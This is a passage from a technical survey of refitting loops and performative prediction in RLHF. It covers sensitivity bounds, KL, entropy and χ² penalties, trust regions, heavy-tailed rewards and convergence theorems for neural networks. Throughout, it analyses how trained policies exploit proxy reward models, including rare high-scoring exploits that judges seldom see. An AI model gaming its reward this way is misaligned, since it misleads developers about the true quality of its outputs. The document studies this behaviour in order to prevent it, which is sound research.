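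An entropy term rounds off the corners. Entropy measures how random the policy's choices are, and adding τ times the entropy to the reward gives a policy that picks each action with probability proportional to exp(value/τ). Xu proves that if rewards change by at most r, the total variation distance between the old and new choices in any state is at most

r/(2τ(1 − λ))

The drawback is that the policy sometimes picks worse actions by design. The bound also covers only one choice at a time, but a language model makes hundreds of choices in a single answer. If the distribution of every token shifts by 1%, the distribution of 100-token answers can shift by as much as 63%.

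### How much randomness the guarantee needs

The simplest responder that can jump has two behaviours, A and B. They produce data a distance D apart, and the payoff gap between them, g(θ), changes by at most k per unit of θ. The responder chooses B with the logistic probability

p = 1/(1 + exp(−g(θ)/τ))

This is the entropy-regularised policy for two actions, and game theorists use the same rule to describe players who learn. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) similarly assumes that applicants who learn by experience choose the second-best manipulation more often as its payoff gets closer to that of the best one.

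The sensitivity follows in three steps:

1. If the probability of B changes from p to p′, a share |p − p′| of the data moves a distance D, so the earth mover's distance is D|p − p′|.
2. The slope of p with respect to the gap is p(1 − p)/τ. It is steepest at a tie, where p is one half and the slope is 1/(4τ).
3. The gap changes by at most k per unit of θ, so p changes by at most k/(4τ).

Together, these give

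ε ≤ kD/(4τ)

The convergence theorem needs ε below γ/β, which this bound guarantees if

τ > kDβ/(4γ)

If the gap does change at rate k at the tie, ε equals kD/(4τ), and at lower temperatures the theorem no longer applies.

The same bound holds for more than two behaviours, as long as k covers the gap between any two of them and D is the largest distance between any two. This follows from a lemma Xu uses about the softmax function, which generalises logistic choice to many options. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves a related bound with a constant of 1/2, where earlier work usually assumed 1. For two options, that constant also gives 1/(4τ).

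Suppose k = 1, D = 10 and β/γ = 2. Then ε is 2.5/τ, and τ must be above 5. The table shows what this means for a responder whose payoff gap equals θ, so the tie is at θ = 0.

| τ | Chance of the better behaviour at θ = 1 | Sensitivity at the tie | Sensitivity at θ = 1 | Range of θ where sensitivity exceeds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 0.5 | 0.495 | None |
| 1 | 73% | 2.5 | 1.97 | −2.9 to 2.9 |
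| 0.2 | 99.3% | 12.5 | 0.33 | −0.92 to 0.92 |
| 0.05 | Over 99.99% | 50 | Below 0.0001 | −0.30 to 0.30 |

At a temperature of 5, a responder one unit from the tie picks the better behaviour only slightly more than half the time. A responder that picks it 99.3% of the time at the same distance has a sensitivity 25 times the limit.

If the probability of B rose in a straight line at its steepest slope, it would go from 0 to 1 over a range of θ that is 4τ/k wide. The best fit moves by at most Dβ/γ when the responder switches completely from one behaviour to the other. The condition on τ requires 4τ/k to be larger than Dβ/γ, which is the same requirement as for the ramp in the previous section. If the tie is in the middle of the range over which the fit can move, a responder that satisfies the condition picks the worse behaviour more than about 12% of the time even at the ends of that range,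 whereas a strong optimizer would rarely pick it there.

The result is similar if the responder always picks the better of two behaviours but perceives θ with error σ. Its sensitivity is then about 0.4D/σ, so in the example σ would have to be above 8 to meet the bound.

### Local and uniform sensitivity

The table also shows a weakness in the argument. At a temperature of 0.2, sensitivity is 12.5 at the tie but only 0.33 one unit away, which is within the limit. The theorem's ε is *uniform*, meaning that one number has to cover every pair of models, whereas *local* sensitivity describes only models near a given θ. A strong optimizer has high local sensitivity close to a tie and almost none elsewhere, where a small change in the score does not alter which behaviour is best. As θ crosses the tie, the data move a total distance of D at any temperature, and lowering the temperature only concentrates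 that movement in a narrower range of θ.

Whether this helps depends on whether refitting moves θ towards the tie or away from it. With the same numbers and the loss ½(θ − 2z)², each refit sets θ to twice the mean of the data. Suppose first that the feedback is self-fulfilling, with A producing data at −5 and B at 5. With τ = 0.2, refitting from θ = 1 gives 9.87 and then stays at 10. Refitting from −1 likewise leads to −10. Refitting converges within a few rounds from every start except the tie, even though uniform sensitivity is 25 times the theorem's limit. However, the theorem's other conclusion, that there is only one stable point, fails.

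Swapping the data, with A at 5 and B at −5, makes the feedback self-defeating. Refitting from θ = 1 gives −9.87, then 10, then −10, and keeps alternating. The only stable point is the tie, where sensitivity is highest. The temperature condition is exact in this case. At τ = 6, the same loop gives −0.83, then 0.69, and converges to zero.

Refitting a proxy reward to remove an exploit is typically self-defeating. When the policy uses the exploit, the judges mark those answers down and the refitted reward for the exploit falls. If the policy then drops the exploit and the new data no longer count against it, its reward can rise again. The reward model that scored answers only by length cycled for this reason. So strong optimizers' insensitivity away from ties is least useful in the loops that developers set up to correct a policy.

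A policy answers many different prompts, so it may still get some of the averaging that helps a bank with many borrowers. If an exploit becomes worthwhile at a different θ for each prompt, and these values are spread evenly over a range of width w, the average sensitivity is only D/w, even for a perfect optimizer. In the example, a width above 20 would satisfy the theorem without any randomness. But some exploits become worthwhile on every prompt at once. For example, a reward for length makes longer answers score higher on every prompt as soon as its weight is positive.

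### Other meanings of capability

Low temperature is one way to describe a capable optimizer, and longer training can have a similar effect. Suppose a policy starts undecided between A and B and follows the gradient of its expected payoff for a time T. Where the two payoffs are equal, its final choice is exactly as sensitive to the payoff gap as that of a logistic responder with temperature 4/T, so doubling the training time has the same effect on this sensitivity as halving the temperature.

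A more capable responder may also have more options. If it discovers behaviour far from anything in earlier data, D grows, and often k does too. When the payoff is a linear score θ·x, the payoff gap between two behaviours changes faster with θ when they are farther apart, so k equals D and the condition becomes τ > D²β/(4γ). Doubling D therefore quadruples the temperature threshold. With β/γ = 2, the temperature would have to exceed 50 for D = 10 and 200 for D = 20.

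More options can also make the response smoother, if they fill the space between the old ones. Suppose the payoff from choosing x is θx − x²/2, and θ rises from 0 to 10. A responder limited to 0 and 10 switches from one to the other when θ passes 5, a jump of 10. One who can choose any whole number from 0 to 10 picks the one nearest to θ, and makes ten jumps of 1. One who can choose any value in that range picks x = θ, so the response has no jumps and a sensitivity of 1, although this responder is the most capable of the three. The smoothing depends on the curved term, x²/2. If the payoff were linear in x, the best choice would be at one end of the range, however many options lay between.

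Capability might instead mean better search. A responder that tries only small changes to its current behaviour can stay on a lower peak of the payoff after a higher one has appeared elsewhere. Geary and colleagues' method for computing strategic responses has this limitation. It finds a local optimum, which is guaranteed to be the best response only if every local optimum is global. A responder that searches locally does not react when two distant peaks tie, so its behaviour changes less often than a perfect optimizer's. It can still jump when its own peak disappears, and it may not jump back when the model returns to its earlier setting. Its behaviour then depends on which models came before, so no memoryless distribution map can describe it.

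## KL penalties, entropy bonuses and trust regions as imposed bounds

Developers who refit a reward model also train the model that responds to it, whereas a bank cannot choose how applicants respond to its credit model. If convergence requires the responding model to have a minimum temperature, developers can set that temperature in the training objective, as the standard KL penalty in RLHF does.

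### What a KL penalty guarantees

Let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives answer y to a prompt, and r(y) the score of that answer. A fixed reference policy, usually the language model before reinforcement learning, gives the same answer with probability π₀(y). The KL divergence measures how far the two policies are apart:

KL(π‖π₀) = the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers drawn from π

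It is zero if the policies are identical and positive otherwise, and its unit is the nat. Developers then train the policy to maximise

average r(y) − τ KL(π‖π₀)

The optimum has an exact formula. Define a new policy by reweighting the reference,

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/τ)/Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the objective gives τ log Z − τ KL(π‖π*). Only the second term depends on π, and it is largest when π equals π*.

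Now suppose a refit changes the score of each answer by Δr(y), and the largest change is ‖Δr‖∞. If the change is phased in gradually, the probability of each answer moves at the rate π(y)(Δr(y) − average Δr)/τ. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes. Since Δr lies between −‖Δr‖∞ and ‖Δr‖∞, its average distance from its own mean is at most ‖Δr‖∞. Therefore

TV(π*, π*_new) ≤ ‖Δr‖∞/(2τ)

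This bound covers whole answers, whereas the one Xu proved for an entropy bonus covers only single tokens. It holds for any reward model, reference policy and answer length, and developers can apply it without knowing which exploits exist. With the temperature formula from the previous section, they can use it to calculate how large τ must be for refitting to converge.

The penalty also delays the switch to a rare exploit until the exploit's score advantage is larger, but it does not make the switch more gradual. Suppose the reference policy uses an exploit once in a million answers, τ is 0.1, and the exploit scores g more than any other answer. The trained policy uses the exploit half the time only when g reaches about 1.4. At g = 0.9 it still uses it less than 1% of the time, and a small change in the score barely changes that rate. At 1.4 the response is as steep as at any other tie, with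 a slope of 1/(4τ).

An entropy bonus is a KL penalty whose reference policy gives every answer the same probability, so the same bound applies. For a language model, that reference produces random tokens, so a strong bonus pushes the policy towards gibberish rather than towards ordinary text, as a KL penalty does. Xu adds that the KL penalty breaks ties between policies that score equally well by favouring the one closest to the reference.

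### How large the coefficient has to be

Total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives no information once ‖Δr‖∞ reaches 2τ. The table lists this threshold for several coefficients. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), which compares training algorithms, uses 0.04 and 0.001. The smallest coefficient, 10⁻⁴, comes from a published experiment with the refitting loop.

| τ | Bound is empty for score changes above | Factor by which an extra 0.01 in score multiplies an answer's odds |
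|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.01 |
| 0.04 | 0.08 | 1.28 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 22,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 3 × 10⁴³ |

If the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, reversing one wrong verdict changes a score by 1. Even with a penalty coefficient of 0.04, the bound then allows any change in the policy. The policy may move much less than that, because the worst case requires it to be near a tie and training often stops before the optimum. But with a coefficient of 10⁻⁴, the optimum is almost the same as it would be without a penalty. A score lead of 0.01 is then enough to offset a reference probability of 10⁻⁴³, roughly that of a particular 100-token answer if each token has a probability of 37%.

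The effect of a coefficient also depends on the scale of the reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training reasoning models, samples several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, as *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) sets out. Two answers with rewards of 0.500 and 0.501 become −1 and 1, just as rewards of 0 and 1 would. If a refit swaps the two rewards, each changes by 0.001 before this step but by 2 after it. Standardising can therefore bring back the jump at a tie that the KL penalty was meant to remove. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on a large open-weight model, and *Aryabhata 2* (2026), on a model for science and mathematics problems, both describe versions of GRPO that subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

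### Penalties and caps

A *trust region* limits how far a single update can move the policy from its previous version. This guarantee differs from the one a KL penalty gives.

Suppose the policy gives two answers equal probability, and a trust region limits each update to a KL divergence of 0.01 nats. The best allowed update raises the first answer's probability to about 57% if it scores even slightly higher than the second, and lowers it to about 43% if it scores slightly lower. This jump is small, but it stays the same size however close the scores are, so sensitivity is infinite where they are equal. Under a KL penalty with a fixed coefficient, a smaller difference in scores produces a smaller change in the policy.

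The same problem arises if developers adjust the coefficient during training to keep the KL divergence near a target, which *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) notes they often do. This turns the penalty into a cap. With a target of 0.5 nats, the policy in the example would give a probability of about 95% to whichever answer scored higher, however close the scores were.

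Most current algorithms approximate a trust region by clipping. They compare each token's new probability with its probability when the policy generated the answer, and give no further credit once the ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. This removes the incentive to move the ratio farther but doesn't prevent it. Even if the ratio never exceeded 1.2, a token with a probability of one in a million could reach 50% in 72 updates, and language models often train for thousands of updates.

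A KL penalty weakens in the same way if its reference policy moves. *Target Policy Optimization* measures the penalty from the policy that generated the latest batch of answers. If each of n updates fully optimised such an objective with the same reward r and coefficient τ, the final policy would be proportional to π₀(y) exp(n r(y)/τ), which is the optimum for a fixed reference π₀ and coefficient τ/n. After 1,000 updates, a coefficient of 0.04 would therefore have the same effect as a coefficient of 0.00004 with a fixed reference.

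Caps still limit the size of a jump. If each of N updates moves the policy by at most d in total variation, two runs from the same starting point end at most 2Nd apart. This bound is informative when developers refit after a few small updates, but not after a long run.

### Heavy-tailed rewards

The formula for the KL-regularised optimum needs a finite Z, which is the average of exp(r(y)/τ) over the reference policy's answers. If the reward has a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme scores become rarer more slowly than exponentially, Z is infinite at every temperature τ, so there is no optimum and the bound does not apply.

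Kwa and colleagues show that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. This policy behaves like the reference nearly all the time and very occasionally produces an answer with an enormous score.

In the following example, the reference policy scores above t with probability 1/t³, for t above 1. The new policy raises that probability to 10/t, which adds more than 10 to the average score in every row. The last column gives the χ² divergence, which is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 over the new policy's answers.

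| Score threshold t | Reference probability | New probability | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 1.06 | 10⁴ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 0.020 | 10⁶ |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10⁸ |

In the last row, the policy differs from the reference in one answer out of 100,000. The data for the next refit hardly change in total variation, and judges who look at a few thousand pairs will probably never see the exploit. Sensitivity in this sense can therefore be low even when the score is entirely misleading.

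This failure requires heavy-tailed errors in the reward model. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality is light-tailed and has no upper bound. They also tested two reward models. On 16,000 texts from a chat model, the scores from a 7-billion-parameter reward model looked roughly normal, which suggests a light tail. A search for high-scoring token sequences found one that was extremely improbable. Using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats to the KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

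Existing reward models therefore don't seem to have this problem, although the tests covered only two, and Kwa and colleagues concede that errors are probably not independent of quality. The simplest remedy is to bound the reward, which makes Z finite and restores the sensitivity bound. However, that bound is still too loose to be useful if τ is small compared with the changes in score.

### Penalising χ² divergence

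In the table above, χ² rises as KL falls. For this reason, *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes χ² as the penalty. The KL penalty on an answer grows with the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y), whereas the χ² penalty grows with the ratio itself.

They assume that the proxy has a positive correlation c with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. If gains are measured in standard deviations under the reference policy, they prove that

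true gain ≥ (1/c)(proxy gain − √((1 − c²) χ²))

With a correlation of 0.5 and a proxy gain of 2, the true reward is certain to improve if χ² is below 5.3. The theorem concerns harm from a fixed proxy and does not directly cover refitting, but a χ² penalty can also reduce sensitivity. If the earlier exploit has a reference probability of one in a million, τ = 0.1, and a refit increases its lead in score from 1 to 2, its probability under a KL penalty rises from 2% to 99.8%. Under a penalty of (τ/2)χ², the optimal probability is roughly the reference probability times a *linear* function of the score, so it stays below one in 40,000.

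The same limit applies to good answers. A correct proof that the reference policy finds once in a million attempts would also remain rare, even though one of the main purposes of training reasoning models is to find such answers more often.

Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to *occupancy measures*, which record how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there. Small changes in action can accumulate over a long task. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the reference in its actions but took patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The median true reward, in thousands, was −72.6 for the reference policy, −599 without a penalty, and −73.4 with a KL penalty on actions. Applying the KL penalty to occupancy measures instead improved it to −48.9, and replacing KL with χ² improved it slightly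 further, to −47.6.

For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the occupancy and action-distribution penalties are the same. The RLHF experiment used a larger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. On that measure, the policy scored 16.94 with a χ² penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty and 9.16 with no penalty, while the reference policy scored 16.37. The choice between χ² and KL mattered much less than having a penalty. In long tasks, the occupancy penalty requires a second network, trained alongside the policy, to estimate the divergence.

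### When the policy is the model

Developers have less control when they retrain a policy on its users' reactions, as with a recommender system that can change what people want to watch. Here the policy is the model and its users are the responder, so the developers cannot set the responder's temperature. They can still add curvature to their own objective, which raises γ in the convergence theorem.

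Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a quadratic penalty on the occupancy measure. Here d(s, a) is an expected count, discounted by λ as before. Each round of retraining maximises

Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) − (κ/2) Σ d(s, a)²

in the environment that the last policy brought about. Suppose that a unit change in d changes the rewards by at most ε_r and the probabilities of moving between states by at most ε_p. With S states, retraining converges to a stable point of the penalised problem if

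κ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − λ)⁴

So for any finite sensitivities, some κ is large enough to make retraining converge. The proof by Perdomo and colleagues does not carry over directly, because a change in users' behaviour also changes which occupancy measures are possible. Mandal and colleagues avoid this problem by proving contraction in the dual problem, where the constraints are fixed.

The required penalty can be far larger than the reward. With 10 states, 4 actions, λ = 0.9, ε_r = 0.01 and ε_p = 0, κ must exceed about 76,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, but the penalty is at least 95,000 for every policy. The optimal policy then spreads its visits as evenly as possible, and the reward has almost no effect on it.

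Mandal and colleagues also bound the reward lost to regularization. For a suitable κ, the stable policy falls short of the best policy in its own environment by at most a constant times S^(3/2)(ε_r + Sε_p)/(1 − λ)⁶. A second bound, on the shortfall from the performative optimum, shrinks with the two-thirds power of the sensitivity when sensitivity is small. Both bounds go to zero as users stop reacting, but in the example the first is about 316,000 times its constant, while no policy can earn more than 10.

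Their experiment shows a less extreme version of the same pattern. One agent steers through a grid while others can override its moves at a penalty, and these other agents choose their actions by a softmax rule. With κ = 1, retraining failed to converge when the other agents' temperature was 0.005. At a temperature of 0.1, it converged if κ was large enough, and converged faster as κ increased.

Later work changes how much regularisation the theory requires. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024) let users adapt over several rounds. The penalty their theorem requires for ordinary retraining grows without limit as the environment depends more strongly on its previous state. In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) use an entropy bonus and prove that,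 if it is strong enough, an algorithm other than ordinary retraining can reach the performative optimum of the regularised objective. But if the transitions between states react too strongly to the policy, no coefficient meets their condition, because a larger bonus also magnifies the effect of those transitions.

### What developers use now

Developers use KL penalties with learned reward models, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that they also use them to train reasoning models on rewards that a program can verify. Recent technical reports show that practice varies.

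*DeepSeek-V3.2* uses both clipping and a KL penalty towards a reference policy in its training objective. It varies the strength of the penalty by domain and finds that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results in mathematics. It also excludes low-scoring answers from training if the policy has moved too far since generating them.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trains specialist models with GRPO, using settings close to those of earlier work. It then combines more than ten specialists by training a single student to minimise a weighted sum of its KL divergences from them. This KL term pulls the student towards policies that reinforcement learning has already changed, rather than limiting the response to a reward. If one specialist jumps after a change in its reward, the term pushes the student to follow. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) keeps the sequence of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning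 and distillation, and credits nearly all of its gains to better training data and environments.

Several smaller projects have dropped the KL penalty and kept clipping. *Aryabhata 2* did so because the policy and a reference model would not both fit in the memory of two GPUs. *TACLer* (2026), which trains models to reason more briefly, did so for performance, and says that without the penalty the policy can reach its full potential and training remains stable. It also raised the upper clipping limit to encourage exploration.

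*DeepTool* (2026), on reasoning with software tools, lists a KL coefficient of zero, which means there is no KL penalty. Its equations also show that clipping has no effect if developers use each batch for only one update, because the new and old probabilities are then equal. For *GLM-5* (2026), a large model for coding and search tasks, developers clip against the probabilities recorded when the policy generated each answer, so they don't need to store earlier versions of the policy.

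Some evidence also supports keeping a penalty. In *Target Policy Optimization*, removing the penalty made GRPO collapse when rewards were sparse, and the error rose during training. However, that penalty used the latest policy as its reference, so it steadied individual updates but did not hold the policy near a fixed starting point.

The reasons in these reports concern memory, performance and training stability, and a developer can do well on all three even if the policy is highly sensitive to its reward. Omitting the penalty is probably least risky in mathematics, where a program checks the answer and there may be little to exploit or refit. With a learned proxy, setting the penalty coefficient to zero makes the bound on sensitivity infinite, so any smoothness must come from something else, such as differences between prompts or a limited amount of training.

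## Neural networks and the choice of distance

Reward models are neural networks, and the loss of a neural network is not strongly convex in its parameters. The convergence theorem therefore does not cover them, even if a KL penalty makes the policy respond smoothly.

A tiny network that multiplies its input by two parameters, a and b, shows how a loss can fail to be convex. If the input and the correct output are both 1, the squared error is ½(ab − 1)². This is zero at a = b = 1 and at a = b = −1, but ½ at their midpoint, a = b = 0, whereas a convex loss is never higher at a midpoint than at both ends. Larger networks have many equivalent versions of every best fit, because swapping two internal units changes the parameters but not the predictions. Refitting could therefore move the parameters a long way without changing any predictions.

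### Comparing models by their predictions

Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, compare models by what they predict instead. Borrowers respond to their predicted risk, not to the weights inside the model, so the distribution map becomes D(f), where f is the prediction function. The distance between two models is the root of

‖f − f′‖² = the average of (f(x) − f′(x))² over the base data

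where the base data are the records as they were before any deployment.

Common losses are strongly convex in the prediction ŷ. Squared error, ½(ŷ − y)², has a curvature of 1 whatever network produced ŷ. Log loss has a curvature of at least 1 in the predicted probability. The theorem also requires a bound M on the slope of the loss in ŷ. For squared error, M is 1 if predictions and outcomes lie between 0 and 1. For log loss, the slope is unbounded near 0 and 1, so the predicted probabilities must stay away from both. If they stay between 1% and 99%, M is 100.

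There are two conditions on the responder. One is a new kind of sensitivity:

χ²(D(f′), D(f)) ≤ ε‖f − f′‖²

Both sides are squared quantities, so √ε replaces the ε of the original theorem. The other condition, a *bounded norm ratio*, requires the average squared difference between any two models on the base data to be at most C times the average on the data that any deployed model produces. This holds if no deployment makes any kind of record more than C times rarer than it is in the base data. Without such a limit, the new data might contain only records on which two models agree, and so give no information about the records on which they differ.

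Theorem 2 of the paper then states that

‖G(f) − G(f′)‖ ≤ (√(Cε) M/γ) ‖f − f′‖

where G(f) is the prediction function after refitting on D(f), and γ is now the strong convexity in ŷ. If the factor is below one, refitting converges at a linear rate to a stable classifier. Its predictions are unique, though many settings of the parameters may produce them.

Khorsandi and colleagues later removed C from the factor by measuring the difference between models on the deployed data instead of the base data. They still assume that the norm ratio is bounded. They also prove that the new limit is tight, meaning that when √ε M/γ exceeds one, refitting fails to converge on at least one problem that meets all the assumptions.

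Mofakhami and colleagues give an example of a responder that meets the conditions. A bank rejects each applicant with probability f(x) + δ, where f(x) lies between 0 and 1 − δ, and each rejected applicant is replaced by one drawn at random from the original population. Both ε and C are 1/δ, M is 1 − δ, and the factor is (1 − δ)/δ. The factor is below one, as the guarantee requires, only if δ exceeds one half, so the bank has to reject even its safest applicants more than half the time. This requirement can therefore be strict even for a responder that reacts gradually.

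The theorem also assumes that the class of prediction functions is convex, meaning that the average of any two available functions is also available. The average of two networks is usually not a network of the same size. For this case Mofakhami and colleagues prove a weaker result for squared error. Suppose the class can approximate the true average outcome for each x to within κ, whatever model is deployed. Then

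‖fₜ₊₁ − fₜ‖ ≤ (2√(Cε) M/γ) ‖fₜ − fₜ₋₁‖ + 2κC/(γc)

where c limits the norm ratio in the other direction. The factor has doubled, so √(Cε) M/γ must be below one half, and in the bank example δ must exceed two thirds. The predictions also no longer converge to a point. They end up in a neighbourhood whose size is proportional to κ, which may be small because large networks can approximate a very wide range of functions.

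### Stationary points

Both versions of the theorem assume that every refit finds the lowest point of a non-convex loss, which ordinary training does not guarantee. Li and Wai (2024), in *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss*, drop this assumption. In their procedure, the developer deploys a model, takes one gradient step on a record from the resulting data, and repeats with the updated model. The loss must be smooth, but it need not be convex in any variable.

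They guarantee only a *stationary* point, which is weaker than a stable point. At a stationary point θ, the slope of the risk on the data D(θ) is zero. Every stable point in the interior of the allowed range is stationary, but so are some points that are not best fits. In the small network above, a = b = 0 is stationary although its loss is ½, and an exact refit would immediately move the parameters away from it.

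Li and Wai prove that over T steps the average squared slope is at most a term that shrinks like 1/√T plus

4Kε(σ₀ + (1 + σ₁²)Kε)

Here σ₀ and σ₁ describe the noise in the gradients, and K limits how much the loss can change with the data. The result holds for any finite ε, whereas refitting with a strongly convex loss can diverge when ε exceeds a limit. It gives no guarantee if the responder jumps, because then no finite ε exists. The extra term also does not shrink with more training. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, its slope never exceeds 1, the gradients are exact, and ε is measured in total variation. Then K is 2 and the extra term is 16ε². Since the squared slope can never exceed 1, the bound is uninformative once ε reaches one quarter.

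*SPRINT-SVRG* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the noise by periodically observing the whole population. Its bound converges faster, at a rate of 1/T, to an error that no longer depends on the noise but is still of order ε² + ε⁴.

In one of Li and Wai's tests, a network with 3,421 parameters learned to detect spam while the spammers adapted. The network got about equally close to a stationary point whether the parameter for the spammers' response was 0, 10 or 100. Li and Wai suspect this is due to how they modeled the response. The simulated spammers took a single gradient step instead of finding their best response, so they could not jump to a distant way of evading the filter.

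### Three distances

These results measure the shift in the data with different distances. Wasserstein-1, W₁, is the earth mover's distance of the original theorem, which counts how much of the data moves and how far. Total variation and χ², which the previous section applied to policies, compare only the density of the data at each possible record:

TV = half the sum of |p_new − p_old|

χ² = the sum of (p_new − p_old)²/p_old

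(For continuous data, integrals replace the sums.) The table compares them on three changes.

| Change in the data | W₁ | TV | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% moves 100 units into an empty region | 1 | 0.01 | Infinite |
| 1% moves 100 units into a region that held 0.01% | 1 | 0.01 | About 1 |
| All of it moves 0.01 units, with no overlap | 0.01 | 1 | Infinite |

The top row could describe a policy that finds a new exploit for one prompt in a hundred, and the bottom row could describe every borrower raising a reported figure by one cent. The exploit is 100 times as large a change as the one-cent increase when measured by W₁, but only a hundredth as large when measured by total variation.

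The right ranking depends on what the developer computes from the data. Suppose it is the average of some quantity that has a value for each record, such as the loss of a fixed model. If the quantity's slope is at most 1, the average changes by at most W₁. If the quantity always lies between 0 and 1, the average changes by at most TV, however abruptly the quantity varies from record to record. For any quantity, the average changes by at most the square root of the product of χ² and the quantity's variance on the old data.

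The mean of the data can therefore move by 1 in the top row but only by 0.01 in the bottom row. The error rate of a fixed classifier, however, changes by at most one percentage point in the top row but could go from 0 to 100% in the bottom row if the classifier's cutoff lies between the old and new positions.

As with the noisy applicants, W₁ is at most the total variation distance times the largest distance between two records. Li and Wai note that total variation is at most half the square root of χ². If the data lie in a bounded space, a limit on χ² therefore also limits the other two distances, but a small W₁ does not limit χ².

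### Oscillation under a tiny shift

Mofakhami and colleagues show that their theorem fails if sensitivity is measured in W₁ instead of χ². In their Proposition 1, retraining oscillates forever even when that sensitivity is arbitrarily small.

In the example with a sensitivity of at most 0.001, a model predicts wx, where w lies between 1,000 and 3,000. In the base data, x is spread evenly between 0 and 0.003. Deploying the model moves all the data to the single point x = w/1,000,000. The loss is lowest when the prediction is 3.75.

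Deploying w = 1,500 puts the data at x = 0.0015, where the best fit is w = 3.75/0.0015 = 2,500. Deploying 2,500 puts the data at 0.0025, where the best fit is 1,500 again. The data move by only 0.001 each time, but the two models' predictions differ by about 1.7 (root mean square) on the base data. The loss is strongly convex in the prediction and has bounded slope, the norm ratio is bounded with C = 3, and the class of functions is convex. If W₁ sensitivity could replace √ε, the contraction factor would be about 0.009, and retraining would converge almost immediately. Making the shift smaller does not help, because the same construction works with steeper models.

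This happens because the models are steep, so a tiny movement in x causes a large change in the prediction. The original theorem rules this out by assuming joint smoothness, which limits how fast the gradient changes with the data. M limits only the size of the gradient, and a neural network can be a very steep function of its inputs.

The proof of Theorem 2 shows what χ² adds. Let the gap be the root-mean-square difference between the two refitted models on D(f). At each record, the proof multiplies the difference between the refitted predictions by the slope of the loss. It then has to limit how much the average of this product changes between D(f) and D(f′). The product may vary abruptly from record to record, so W₁ is no use. Mofakhami and colleagues write the change in density as a relative change, (p_f − p_f′)/p_f, weighted by p_f. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the change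 in the average to

M × gap × √χ²

Strong convexity makes the same change at least γ × gap², and dividing by the gap gives a contraction. Total variation would not be enough, because it would replace the gap with the largest difference at any single record, which would not cancel with the gap.

Capping how steep the network can be would partly fix the problem with W₁. The squared gap would then be at most proportional to W₁, which would limit any lasting oscillation to a size proportional to the sensitivity but would not make it die out.

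### Exploits outside the old data

The relative change in density has p_f in its denominator. If one model's data include records that never occur under another model, the χ² divergence is infinite and the assumption fails. The guarantee for neural networks therefore doesn't cover any exploit that moves the policy into a region where the old data had zero density.

It also excludes exploits that were merely rare. For squared error on yes-or-no outcomes, the condition for convergence implies that χ² between the data of any two models is below 1. A behaviour that makes up a share q of the data under one model can then make up at most

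q + √(q(1 − q))

under any other. Something that occurs in 1% of outputs can rise to 11% at most, and something that occurs in one output in a million can rise to about one in a thousand. Strictly speaking, a language model gives every answer some probability, and a KL penalty confines the optimal policy to answers that the reference policy can produce, so χ² need not be infinite. But if an exploit goes from one output in a million to half of them, χ² is 250,000.

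The condition is stricter still when two reward models differ only in how they score the exploit. Suppose a reward model's score is the predicted probability that judges will approve an output, and the exploit appears in one output in a million, both in the base data and under the first reward model. If the first model gives the exploit a score of 0.3 and the second gives it 0.8, their squared difference averaged over the base data is only 0.00000025. The theorem requires the exploit's share of outputs to change by less than 0.5 in a million, but a policy trained to the optimum with a KL coefficient of 0.1 would use the exploit about 150 times as often under the second reward model.

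The theorem bounds the response in terms of how much two models differ on existing data, but a policy trained on a proxy reward responds to the scores of any outputs it can reach. Developers can measure how well a refitted reward model agrees with the old one on old outputs, but close agreement does not imply a small change in the policy.

Bounds in W₁ allow data to enter regions that were previously empty. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2026) uses this in a version of refitting that prepares for further shifts. Each new model minimises the loss on a worst-case distribution, which a penalty on Wasserstein distance keeps near the observed data. That distribution can contain records unlike any observed, whereas a limit on KL divergence would only allow the observed records to be reweighted. Wang and colleagues prove that the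 procedure converges to a stable point, but their proof requires a loss that is strongly convex in the parameters.

Except for Li and Wai's theorem, the available guarantees therefore cover either a neural network or a responder that reaches new regions, but not both. Their theorem allows W₁ and a non-convex loss together, but it guarantees only an approximately stationary point, with an error that grows with the sensitivity.

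### Coverage and a limit at one

Total variation is the right distance when the developer needs a probability to stay correct, as in *conformal prediction*. This method replaces a single prediction with a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It scores how badly each label fits the model's output and keeps every label whose score is below a threshold set using held-out records. A lender might get {repay}, {default}, or the uninformative set {repay, default}.

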